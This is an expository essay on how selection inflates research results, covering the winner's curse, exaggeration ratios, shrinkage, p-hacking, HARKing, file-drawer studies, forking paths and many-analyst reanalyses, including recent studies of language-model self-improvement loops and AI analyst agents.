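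The bias accumulates when a team reuses the same data for each choice. Suppose the team first picks the test that gives the largest gain, then the most favourable exclusion rule for that test, then the most favourable age limit, and so on. Any luck that helped the first choice also raises the score of every later variant. If each variant also adds a new error with a standard deviation of 1, keeping the best of four adds 1.029 on average in every round. After five rounds, the final score overstates the truth by about 5.1.

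Part of the gap between 1.87 and 5.1 arises because errors accumulate even without selection. The sum of five random steps has a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24. Dividing 5.1 by this gives 2.3 standard deviations, which is still more than 1.87 and about what one would expect from the best of more than 50 independent results. A search in rounds selects for luck efficiently because it drops unlucky beginnings early and uses the remaining attempts to extend lucky ones.

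Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, summarise results on how large the errors can get when an analyst computes *k* averages from a sample of *n* people. If the analyst chooses all *k* in advance, the largest error grows in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*). If the choice of later averages may depend on earlier results, it can grow in proportion to √(*k* / *n*). Raising *k* from 20 to 2,000 multiplies the first quantity by 1.6 and the second by 10.

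Two rounds of questions are enough to produce the faster growth in error. One example first measures the correlation between each of 400 attributes and an outcome, then uses the results to combine the attributes into a single prediction. Each correlation includes a small error due to chance, and the combined prediction adds these errors together. Using fresh data for every question would prevent this, but *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that the amount of data required then rises in proportion to the number of questions.

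These are worst cases, and actual searches seem to inflate results less. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high, depending on the model and the task. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high.

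A score from 16 questions has a standard error of 10 to 12.5 points if accuracy lies between 20% and 80%. The overstatement after 20 rounds was only about one or two standard errors, whereas the additive model would predict more than 20 standard errors. One likely reason is that when a version wins by luck, most later versions fail to beat its score unless its luck carries over to them. With 16 questions, the gain of a version accepted in the first round was overstated by 9 points on average, but the gain of one that replaced an earlier winner was overstated by only 5. Hu and Tang call this possible limiting effect "lock-in" and say that they have not isolated its cause. A lucky version can also keep out a better one.

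The figure of 5.1 assumes that every step inherits all the luck of the step before, so it is not a forecast for a typical project. How close a project comes to 5.1 depends on how much of the earlier luck each new variant keeps, and a paper that describes one path seldom includes that information.

### Exaggeration at the significance threshold

Selection can inflate a result even when a team runs only one analysis. Suppose the true effect equals one standard error, and the team publishes only if its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, which is the usual threshold for significance. Every published estimate is then at least 1.96 times the true effect. The average is higher still. For a bell curve centred on 1 and cut off below 1.96, it is

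1 + φ(0.96) / (1 − Φ(0.96)) = 1 + 0.252 / 0.169 ≈ 2.5

The published effect is on average two and a half times its true size, even though each team did only one analysis and reported it accurately. The same constraint applies to the memory team, whose standard error of 1.8 points means that no gain smaller than 3.6 points could have reached significance. If the true gain is 2 points, the team could not have published that figure as a significant finding.

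Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which statistically significant estimates overstate the size of the true effect. This ratio depends only on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error, and hence on the study's statistical power.

| True effect, in standard errors | Statistical power | Average significant estimate, as a multiple of the true effect |
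|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 2 | about 50% | 1.4 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 |

*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proved that the exaggeration ratio always falls as power rises, which earlier papers had shown only by simulation, and that a stricter significance threshold raises it. The Bonferroni method therefore makes false positives rarer but increases the exaggeration in the results that pass. When the true effect is one standard error, the usual 95% confidence interval contains it in only 84% of the studies that reach significance.

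Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 Americans, which found that the most attractive parents had a daughter as their first child 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points had a p-value of 0.015, which implies a standard error of 3.3 points, so only a difference of at least 6.5 points could have been significant. But other research on sex ratios at birth has mostly found differences of around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of this size would exaggerate it eightfold on average and point in the wrong direction 19% of the time. If it were 0.3 points, such a result would exaggerate it 25-fold on average and point in the wrong direction about 40% of the time.

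That calculation relies on an effect size from outside the study, and critics can dispute the choice. The study's own estimate would be a worse guide because it has already been through the selection process. Even so, as van Zwet and Cator note, researchers often use a significant pilot result to decide how many people to recruit for the main trial. If the pilot exaggerates the effect, a small trial looks sufficient but has too little power to detect the real effect. Low power is common even among full trials. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) reports that a study with the median power of 13% overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 if it reaches significance, and gives this exaggeration as a large part of the reason replications disappoint.

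### What the number of attempts tells a reader

Suppose the memory team had added a footnote saying "We tried twenty analyses." To correct the result, a reader would also need to know how the team chose which analysis to report and how the twenty were related. If the team chose its analysis for a reason unrelated to the results, such as a computer crash, the excess is zero. If it took the best of the twenty, the excess is 1.87 standard errors if the analyses were independent and 0.84 if they had a correlation of 0.8. A search in rounds on the same data could produce a larger excess.

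A rough count of the analyses a team tried is usually almost as useful as an exact one, because the first few add the most inflation. If the results are independent, going from one attempt to four raises the expected best result by 1.03 standard errors, while going from twelve to twenty raises it by only 0.24. Even when the team tried only one analysis, the published result can still be inflated if the team would not have reported a result that missed the threshold.

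Trying many analyses doesn't make a result false either. If the best of twenty is six standard errors above zero, chance alone would produce a result that far from zero in about one of every 25 million such searches. Subtracting 1.87, the average for the best of twenty analyses when there is no real effect, still leaves most of the estimate. But a result at 2.17 standard errors is not good evidence of an effect after twenty attempts, because it is only slightly above that average.

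### Correcting the best result

A reader who knows how much true effects vary can correct the estimate directly. Suppose that the true effects of the options vary around a mean *μ* with standard deviation *τ*, and that each estimate *b* has an independent error with standard deviation *s*. The estimates then have a variance of *τ*² + *s*², of which only *τ*² comes from real differences. If both distributions are bell curves, the same fraction of any estimate's distance from the mean is real on average, and the best guess at the true effect is

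*μ* + *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²) × (*b* − *μ*)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the mean, barely moving a precise one but moving a noisy one most of the way. Van Zwet and Cator give the version with a mean of zero. *SAGE* (2026) uses the general version for a series of changes to an AI system's instructions, each of which had beaten the alternatives in a comparison. The observed gains compounded to 29.4%, but the noise exceeded the spread of true effects, so the formula removes more than half of a typical gain's distance from the mean.

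The formula passes a simple check. Take twelve options whose true effects vary as much as the errors do, with *μ* = 0 and *τ* = *s* = 1. The highest estimate averages 1.63 × √2, or 2.3. Shrinkage halves it to 1.15, and Arbuzov's formula for the excess in this situation also gives 1.15, so the correction is exactly right on average. The number of options does not appear in the shrinkage formula. (Whether a Bayesian can therefore ignore unreported attempts is a matter of dispute.)

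For the memory team, *b* is 4 points and *s* is 1.8. If the true effects of memory exercises average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the corrected gain is 2.2 points. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the corrected gain is 0.9. If the standard deviation is 1 point and the average effect is also 1 point, it is 1.7. With the same data, the corrected gain depends heavily on what the reader believes about memory exercises in general.

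Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy works on the same principle, and Ben-Haim objects to it by asking where these distributions come from. A paper usually reports the standard error, but rarely *μ* or *τ*. The published literature is a poor source for them because its estimates have passed through the same filters. Van Zwet and Cator got around this by using results from before the selection took place. Medical researchers often run a preliminary test on every factor that might matter before deciding which ones to put in their main analysis, and some papers print all of these preliminary results. Van Zwet and Cator collected 732 of them from 51 articles.

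The reader must also know that the errors are roughly independent and that the search did not accumulate lucky results by reusing one dataset. In Hu and Tang's experiments, shrinkage worked well within a single round, cutting the average overstatement of the winners' advantage from 5 points to 0.6 when the selection set had 16 questions. But it could not identify the inflation that accumulated when many rounds reused the same questions. Measuring that inflation required questions the search had never used.

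Other methods do not need a known spread. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) presents one that makes a large adjustment when many candidates finish close together and almost none when the winner is far ahead. No method is best for every purpose, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026), partly because removing bias from an estimate tends to make it more variable. A method that compares the winner with its rivals also needs the rivals' results, so the memory team could use it but someone who has only the published 4 points could not.

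## Selection among work that was done: p-hacking, HARKing and unpublished studies

Selection can happen at several points in the search tree. Researchers may choose which analyses of a dataset, or which whole studies, to report, and journals then choose among the papers submitted. These practices have separate names partly because different people carry them out and partly because detecting them takes different evidence.

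### Where each practice cuts the tree

P-hacking means analysing the data from a single study in several ways and reporting only the results that reached significance. The memory team p-hacked when it ran all twelve analyses and reported only the one with p = 0.03.

Selective outcome reporting hides a larger part of the tree. Researchers measure something, dislike the result, and leave the measure out of the paper. If the team never mentions that its participants also took a digit test and a reading test, readers don't see eight of the twelve analyses. Many writers treat this as a kind of p-hacking, but outsiders have a better chance of catching it, because a questionnaire or trial registration may list the missing measure, whereas a deleted analysis usually leaves no trace.

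The psychologist Norbert Kerr introduced the term HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", in 1998. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* defines it as reporting a hypothesis formed after the fact as if it had come first. The researchers report the same branch of the search but misrepresent how they reached it. Suppose the memory team expected the exercise to help students, found nothing, noticed the gain among retired adults, and then wrote an introduction explaining why older people have the most to gain. The new introduction doesn't change the p-value, but a reader who believes the team predicted an effect in retired adults has little reason to ask what happened to the students.

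The term "file drawer" comes from a 1979 article by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and refers to whole studies that researchers finished but never published. If the memory team had tested a two-week version of the exercise the year before, seen no gain and not published the result, that study would be in its file drawer.

Editors and reviewers make the final selection. If three teams submit equally careful studies of the exercise and the journal accepts only the one with a significant gain, its readers see a biased sample even though every team reported everything. Publication bias means that a study's chance of publication depends on its results. Some researchers use the term only for journals' decisions, and others also include studies that authors never submit.

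### How far p-hacking can go

Psychologists knew before 2011 that colleagues dropped inconvenient measures and analyses. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall in *False-Positive Citations* that people considered this a minor wrong, like jaywalking, until simulations suggested it was a serious one, more like bank robbery.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn had published those simulations in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). Each simulated experiment compared groups of 20 people whose scores came from the same bell curve, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. The simulated researcher could try more than one version of the analysis and succeeded if at least one gave p < 0.05. The table shows how often that happened in 15,000 runs.

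| What the researcher could do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| A. Use either of two outcome measures (correlation 0.5) or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 people per group if the first 20 gave no significant result | 7.7% |
| C. Control for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and compare any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
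| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

No single kind of flexibility raises the false-positive rate above 13%, but combining them multiplies the number of possible analyses, like successive forks in a tree. Three choices of outcome, two sample sizes, three ways of treating gender and four comparisons of conditions make about 72 analyses. If these were independent, at least one would almost always give a false positive. Because they share most of their data, the chance of at least one false positive is about the same as for 18 independent tests.

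Adding participants produces more false positives when researchers check the results often. If there is no real effect, a researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding one person to each, and stops when the result is significant or the groups reach 50 will find a false effect 22% of the time. In one survey, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results.

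Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to reach an impossible conclusion. They asked 20 undergraduates to listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track that came with Windows 7. The students then gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After the researchers adjusted for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with p = 0.040. Since the researchers had assigned the songs at random and a song cannot change a birth date, the difference was a false positive.

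Every statement in that account is true. The full report, later in the same article, adds that there were 34 students and a third song, "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles. The researchers had looked at the results after roughly every ten participants, with no plan for when to stop. They had also collected a dozen answers from each student, including the square root of 100 and how much the student would enjoy eating at a diner. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

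The article argues that many decisions have no clearly correct answer, so a researcher who hopes for a significant result can, without bad faith, prefer whichever option produces it. Among about 30 published articles on reaction times, some counted a response as "too slow" after a cutoff of between 1 and 5 seconds, while others removed the slowest 2.5% or 10%. None of these rules is plainly wrong, so each is easy to defend afterwards.

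### Studies that never became papers

The simulations show what p-hacking could do but don't measure how often researchers do it. Unpublished studies are also hard to measure, because normally nobody can count them. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, were able to count them using the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), which lists every experiment the programme has run, whatever happened to the results. TESS is an American programme that invites researchers to propose survey experiments, sends the proposals to reviewers, and pays a survey firm to run the best ones on a representative sample of adults.

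The archive held 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched for papers based on each one and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they found none. They could classify the results of 221 experiments, counting a result as strong if the data supported all or most of the hypotheses and as null if they supported few or none.

| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
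|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |

Strong results were three times as likely as null results to reach print, and most of the difference arose before any editor could have seen a manuscript. Of the experiments that the authors did write up, 64% of those with strong results and 59% of those with null results were in print. If authors had written up null results as often as strong ones, and the same 59% had then succeeded, 56% of all null results would have reached print instead of 21%. (The 59% comes from only 17 experiments, so it is a rough figure.)

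Poor quality probably doesn't explain the missing papers, because all the proposals had survived competitive review and TESS required samples large enough to detect the expected effects. Of 26 authors who explained in detail why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought such a paper had no chance of publication, even though some of them found the result interesting. Nine had prioritized other projects. The remaining two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

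A later count suggests that researchers now leave fewer null results unwritten. For the working paper *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) surveyed people who had applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018. The 107 whose experiments TESS had funded left 28% of null results unwritten, down from 65% in the earlier count. They published 46% of null results and 75% of significant ones. The published version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, also reports a substantially smaller problem than in the previous decade. The working paper also covers 268 experiments that applicants ran after TESS had turned them down, mostly with cheap online samples. Applicants left 41% of the null results from these experiments unwritten. Perhaps researchers abandon a study more easily when it cost little, although the difference from 28% could be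 due to chance.

Registries, where researchers record studies before running them, offer another way to count unpublished work. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* followed 169 studies from the Open Science Framework, a website that hosts such records. At least four years after registration, researchers had publicly shared 104 of them, or 62%. When asked about the rest, they most often mentioned practical obstacles such as lack of time or a change of job, followed by null results and then rejection by journals. Because studies can go unshared for reasons other than their results, a simple count of unpublished work would exaggerate the bias from selection by result.

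### Authors and editors

In Moniz and colleagues' data, journals eventually published 82% of the significant results that TESS researchers submitted and 81% of the null ones. These similar rates suggest that authors cause most of the selection, but they don't rule out a preference among editors, because authors had already chosen which null results to submit. If they sent only the most interesting ones, editors could have favored significant results and still published both kinds at similar rates. Authors also abandon null results because they expect journals to reject them, so journals can influence which results are published even when no editor sees the paper.

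*Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) examines about 20,000 test results from 705 manuscripts, including initial and final drafts of accepted papers, at the *Journal of Human Resources*, a leading economics journal. When the manuscripts arrived, their results already had a hump around the 5% and 10% significance thresholds. If authors didn't select results, the distribution should be smooth there. Editors reduced the hump, since the papers they rejected without review had a larger one than the papers they sent out. Reviewers had the opposite effect because they favored papers with results near the thresholds. The two effects roughly cancelled, so the full review process barely changed the distribution.

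Some of those manuscripts had probably been through other journals first, and their authors may have revised them to please reviewers there, so earlier reviewers may have contributed to the hump at submission. But in an anonymous survey by Brodeur and colleagues, many applied microeconomists admitted to selecting what to report before they submitted anything. Around half had at least once reported only some of the outcomes or analyses behind a paper, and 26% had changed a hypothesis to fit the results. In the past five years, about 30% had stopped a study or held back a paper because of null findings.

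These studies suggest that authors do most of the selecting, at least in survey experiments and applied economics. But authors choose partly according to what they think journals will publish, so changing journals' practices might still help.

### Selection within papers and between them

The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks that discussions of publication bias pay too much attention to unpublished papers. A 2014 post on his blog listed three processes that can bias published results: leaving studies in the file drawer, nudging near-significant results over the significance threshold, and adjusting an analysis in response to the data, which can bias a result even if the researcher runs only one analysis. In a later post, Gelman wrote that he suspected selection within publications does more harm than selection between them. He doubted that researchers have many finished papers in their drawers,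 and thought they have enough freedom to find some kind of success in most datasets.

*Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) makes the fullest case for this view. Psychology experiments had such low statistical power that most should have failed, yet nearly all published ones succeeded. The usual explanation was that the failures sat unpublished in file drawers. Nelson and colleagues reply that this assumes researchers run one analysis and give up if it fails, when in practice they try removing outliers or look at a subgroup. They argue that researchers shelved a study only when p-hacking failed too, so the drawers were "overflowing with failed analyses of the studies that we did publish".

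They also argue that a professor who had run hundreds of undersized experiments, each with a single analysis, would have noticed that most failed and started recruiting more people. Samples stayed small, which suggests that small studies kept appearing to work.

If a field studied only effects that don't exist and ran one analysis per study, it would get 19 failures for every significant result. With the four freedoms that Simmons and colleagues simulated, it would get only about two failures for every three significant results. The field could then produce a literature made up entirely of false positives while leaving only a modest number of failed studies unpublished.

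P-hacking also undermines a standard defence against the file drawer. Rosenthal proposed working out how many hidden studies it would take to overturn a set of published ones. Suppose ten studies of the memory exercise each report a gain 2.17 standard errors above zero. Their sum is 21.7. Adding *N* hidden studies that average zero leaves the sum alone but raises its standard deviation under the null hypothesis from √10 to √(10 + *N*). With a one-sided threshold of 1.645, the combined result stays significant until

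*N* = (21.7 / 1.645)² − 10 ≈ 164

Few people would believe that 164 studies were hidden. The course notes *File drawer effect* quote Rosenthal's "cheering lesson" that a large enough body of evidence rules out the file drawer. But suppose the exercise has no effect and ten teams each publish the highest of twelve independent estimates, which is on average 1.63 standard errors above zero. The same calculation then gives about 88 hidden studies. A reader would conclude that the effect must be real, even though no studies are hidden and the exercise does nothing.

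One objection to Gelman's view is that p-hacking is unlikely to work in study after study. Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) points out that even if p-hacking works 60% of the time, two studies in a row will succeed only 36% of the time. Five in a row would succeed about 8% of the time. Psychology papers often report several successful studies, so there should be plenty of failed ones too, unless researchers p-hacked much harder than in the simulations. The TESS archive shows that researchers do shelve whole studies. Nelson and colleagues inferred what is in the file drawer from what a researcher would plausibly do, without counting the studies in it.

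TESS also publishes its questionnaires, so readers can check what the published papers left out. In *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits compared 32 published psychology studies with their questionnaires. About 70% of the papers left out at least one outcome measure, and about 40% left out an experimental condition. For 17 studies with missing outcomes, Franco and colleagues ran the omitted tests. Roughly two-thirds of the reported tests were significant, compared with a quarter of the unreported ones, and the reported effects were about twice as large.

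The contrast is milder in the file-drawer counts from the same programme, where 53% of the published experiments had strong results, compared with 30% of the unpublished ones. This comparison favours Gelman, but it is rough because it sets individual tests in a few psychology papers against whole experiments in several disciplines, and because the researchers could not be sure that the authors had run every omitted test. The two kinds of selection also overlap. Franco and colleagues relied on authors to describe their own results, so an experiment that an author had p-hacked into significance counted as strong rather than null.

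*It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used language models to classify about 100,000 political science articles. Of those that relied on statistics, fewer than 2% had abstracts that reported only null results. The researchers estimate that significant results are ten to a hundred times as likely as null results to be published. In the first TESS study, strong results were only three times as likely as null results to be published. Part of the gap between these estimates may come from authors who turn a null result into a significant one, or leave it out of the abstract, so that the study is never counted as null. But the larger estimate depends on assumptions about how many true effects there are and how well studies detect them, and Briggs and colleagues say that they cannot separate what authors do from what journals do with their data.

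Gelman is probably right about fields where one dataset allows many analyses and a study costs too much to discard. Where studies are cheap and quick, or where a company can leave an unfavourable drug trial unpublished, the file drawer may matter as much or more. Neither kind of selection means that most findings point in the wrong direction. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* examined 16 collections of results from different fields and found that most of the statistically significant results seemed to point in the right direction, despite clear signs of selection in some collections.

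### Good reasons to drop a branch

Researchers have to drop most of what they try. Some participants fall asleep, some questions turn out to be confusing, and some ideas aren't worth another year of work. Including faulty measurements would make the results worse, and Simmons and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes need to exclude data to interpret a finding correctly.

Suppose the memory team begins with a pilot of 40 people, using a program that should display each word for two seconds. The exercise group does no better than the other group. Somebody then checks the log and finds that the program skipped words for some participants. The team fixes the fault, recruits new people, finds the 4-point gain, and doesn't mention the pilot. Skipped words are a very good reason to discard a recall test, but the team might not have checked the log if the pilot had shown a large gain.

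Even when the fault is real, the false-positive rate depends on whether the team would have discarded the pilot if its result had been significant. Suppose the exercise does nothing. If the team would have discarded the pilot whatever its result, the main study has the usual 5% chance of a false positive. If the team would have kept a significant pilot, and looks for a fault only after a disappointing one, it gets a second chance at a false positive. Its risk is 5% + 95% × 5%, or 9.8%, if it always finds a fault, and 7.4% if it finds one half the time. Simmons and colleagues list the decision about whether early data were "a pilot study or part of the experiment proper" among the choices their simulations left out.

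A reason for dropping a branch is legitimate, then, if it would have applied equally to a favourable result. Researchers can rarely be sure that their own reasons pass this test, but they can make the decision in a way that doesn't depend on their being honest with themselves. The memory team could check every log before calculating any scores, or ask someone who doesn't know which group did the exercise to decide which sessions to exclude. If it is too late for either, the team can report the result with and without the excluded data, which is one of the six requirements Simmons and colleagues proposed for authors.

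Stopping work on an idea is also a different decision from leaving it out of the record. The nine TESS researchers who turned to other projects after a null result may have spent their time well, but the next team could still have learned what happened from a two-page note on each experiment. Researchers with unshared registered studies most often gave practical reasons, such as lack of time. That reason can be hard to classify, because a researcher may truly have no time to write up a null result but would have found time for a significant one.

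## Analyses that could have been run on the same data

A researcher can run one analysis, report it accurately, and still publish a p-value that is too small. Suppose the memory team had looked over the scores, run only the analysis that seemed sensible instead of all twelve, and got p = 0.03. Whether a reader can trust that number depends on what the team would have done with different scores.

### One test, chosen after a look at the data

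Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, named this problem after a story by Jorge Luis Borges. They write *T* for the result of a test, *y* for the data, and φ for all the choices that go into the test, such as whom to exclude. They then separate four ways of working:

- Only one test is possible: *T*(*y*).
- The researcher fixes the choices in advance: *T*(*y*; φ).
- The researcher runs one test, but other data would have led to other choices: *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)).
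- The researcher runs many tests and reports the best, which is p-hacking: *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)).

When critics object to multiple tests, researchers often reply that they ran only one. Running only one test rules out p-hacking, but it doesn't show that they chose their analysis before seeing the data.

Suppose the memory team had settled on word recall and on excluding inattentive participants, but not on which age group to test. It calculates the averages and finds that the exercise put retired adults 4 points ahead and made no difference to students. The team reasons that older people have more memory to regain, so it tests the retired adults. If the students had shown the larger difference, the team would have reasoned that young people pick up new techniques faster and tested the students instead. Both explanations are reasonable, and the team runs only one test in either case.

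The p-value of 0.03 meant that 300 of 10,000 shuffles of the retired adults' labels gave a difference of at least 4 points. But if the students' labels had been shuffled too, the students would have shown the larger difference in many of those shuffles, and the team would have tested them instead. A fair simulation has to include that decision, so it shuffles the labels in both groups and records the larger of the two differences, in either direction. If the groups are the same size and their scores vary equally, about 590 of the 10,000 shuffles now reach 4 points, and the p-value is 0.06. The team's chance of a false positive at the usual threshold of 0.05 is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%, the same as if it had run both tests and reported the better one.

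Choices based on the data do damage when they depend on the comparison being tested, but some are harmless. Suppose the team excludes those who fail the attention check only if more than a tenth of participants fail it. Everyone took the check before the month began, and shuffling the labels doesn't change who failed, so the team would make the same choice on every shuffle. Rubin, in *the garden of forking paths*, a summary of a 2017 paper, uses a broader definition. His example is a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire because its answers don't fit well with the others in that sample, but who might have kept it with another sample. In a randomised experiment, if the researcher judges the fit without looking at who received the treatment, the false-positive rate is 5% whether the question stays or goes, and therefore 5% overall.

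One remedy Rubin favours is a stricter significance threshold, halved for one fork and quartered for two. The memory team would need p ≤ 0.025, and its result would not meet that threshold. Forks are hard to count, though, because a team may not realise that it would have faced a choice if the data had been different.

### Can anyone know what a researcher would have done?

The psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported in 2013 that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink, a statistically significant difference. Gelman and Loken accepted that the pair had not tried many analyses in search of a result, but pointed to choices they could easily have made differently. Beall and Tracy combined red and pink, though a difference in either colour alone would also have fitted their theory. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all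 other days. Another team published a study of fertility and voting in the same journal that year and also reported statistically significant results, but compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. That team reported opposite patterns in single and married women, whereas Beall and Tracy reported one pattern for all women.

Tracy and Beall objected that they had set out to test one hypothesis, which came from earlier research, and that readers might take speculation about their methods as fact. Their complaint has some merit, because a critic who says "you would have analysed other data differently" is making a claim about events that never happened, and the researchers can't disprove it.

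Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to criticize researchers for analyses they might have run on different data. They reply that a p-value depends on all the other datasets that chance might have produced, and that its calculation assumes the same analysis in each one. A researcher who reports p = 0.03 is therefore already claiming to know what they would have done with other data. The critic only asks for evidence of that claim, such as a plan written before the data arrived.

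Gelman (2014) found a hint in Tracy and Beall's later work of what they would have done with different data. When a new study failed to show the effect, they proposed that it depended on the weather, found some support for this in their earlier data, and ran another study, whose results supported it. They reported all of these studies, and testing a revised idea on new participants is good practice. But their analysis changed when the data changed, which makes it harder to believe that only one analysis had ever been possible.

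The reply undermines the p-value but doesn't settle whether the finding is true, as Gelman and Loken acknowledge. It also doesn't show how far off the p-value is. With one fork between two independent groups, the p-value doubled from 0.03 to 0.06. With a dozen forks, it could be worthless, or nearly right if all the paths lead to similar results. A researcher might also answer that papers should report whatever turned up, expected or not. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this view, but anyone who takes it can't use the p-value as evidence.

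### Running every defensible analysis

Researchers can run the analyses a team might have run instead of arguing about them. This is called multiverse analysis, after a 2016 paper by Sara Steegen, Gelman and two colleagues. Researchers list the choices and the defensible options for each, remove combinations that make no sense, run the rest on the same data, and report every result.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who had earlier measured how much p-hacking could raise the false-positive rate, developed the specification curve to display the results. The researcher plots the estimates from lowest to highest with their confidence intervals, above a grid that marks which options produced each one. The table arranges the memory team's results the same way, using invented numbers and scoring all three tests out of 100.

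| Gain in points | Test | Inattentive participants | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | Digits | Kept | Students |
| −0.8 | Digits | Excluded | Students |
| −0.4 | Reading | Kept | Students |
| 0.1 | Reading | Excluded | Students |
| 0.3 | Words | Kept | Students |
| 0.5 | Digits | Kept | Retired |
| 0.6 | Words | Excluded | Students |
| 0.9 | Digits | Excluded | Retired |
| 1.2 | Reading | Kept | Retired |
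| 1.7 | Reading | Excluded | Retired |
| 2.9 | Words | Kept | Retired |
| 4.0 | Words | Excluded | Retired |

The published 4 points is the highest of the twelve estimates, and the median is about half a point. Excluding inattentive participants raises the gain every time, and retired adults do better than students on every test. The curve can't show whether the team picked an estimate that was high by chance, as a sceptic would say, or whether the exercise really helps only with words and only in older people. If the second explanation is right, only the last two rows measure the effect.

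The result also depends on who lists the alternative analyses. An author who wants a finding to look solid can list only those that agree with it. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, call this a persistent challenge for such methods. One way around it is to give the data to other people and let them choose their own analyses.

### Giving the same data to many analysts

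The best-known early attempt is a 2018 project by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, who gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. According to Bertran and colleagues, 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

The organisers of such projects may choose questions on which they expect analysts to disagree. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, started from a stratified random sample of papers published between 2009 and 2018. They took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave it, with the original data, to at least five analysts who worked separately. In total, 457 people carried out 504 reanalyses.

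Each analyst did two tasks. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach a single conclusion about the claim. In the second, they produced one estimate to compare with the original, following instructions that matched the original analysis on choices such as which measurement to use. The project converted the estimates to Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If word-recall scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the memory team's 4-point gain would be *d* = 0.4.

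Aczel and colleagues counted two estimates as the same if they differed by no more than 0.05, or half a point on that memory test. By this standard, 34% of the reanalyses matched the original, and 57% did with a margin of 0.20. The analysts agreed more often about conclusions, with 74% reaching the original one, 24% finding no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% finding the opposite effect.

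For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original conclusion. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five reanalyses of a claim would agree only about 22% of the time, so some claims must be much more fragile than others. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational data, as one would expect if experiments leave the analyst fewer choices. Analysts who gave their own statistical skills high ratings disagreed with the original conclusions about as often as the rest.

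The reanalyses tended to find smaller effects than the original papers. The average effect was 0.73 in the original papers and 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the medians were 0.43 and 0.35. If the original authors had chosen their analyses without regard to the results, one might expect the reanalyses to come out higher as often as lower. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. The drop may also have arisen because the project took only claims that rested on a statistically significant result, which favours analyses that happened to come out high, even when the original authors ran only one. The drop is therefore good evidence that selection occurred at some stage, but not necessarily that the original authors did the selecting.

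The amount of disagreement is uncertain too. The analysts could read the original paper, which may have led them towards its methods, and some may have wanted to find something new. Five analysts are too few to show the full range of possible answers.

### AI analysts with opposing beliefs

Projects like these usually record what each analyst reported, but not what the analyst tried before that. AI agents (language models that can write and run code) leave a log of every attempt. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) used such logs to study how analysts with different beliefs come to disagree.

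Miao and colleagues chose four disputed questions: how immigration changes support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each a short description of a scientist with a strong belief. For example, one immigration persona wanted much tougher laws and the other wanted much looser ones. They ran 20 agents per persona, or 160 in all, and gave both sides of each question the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously.

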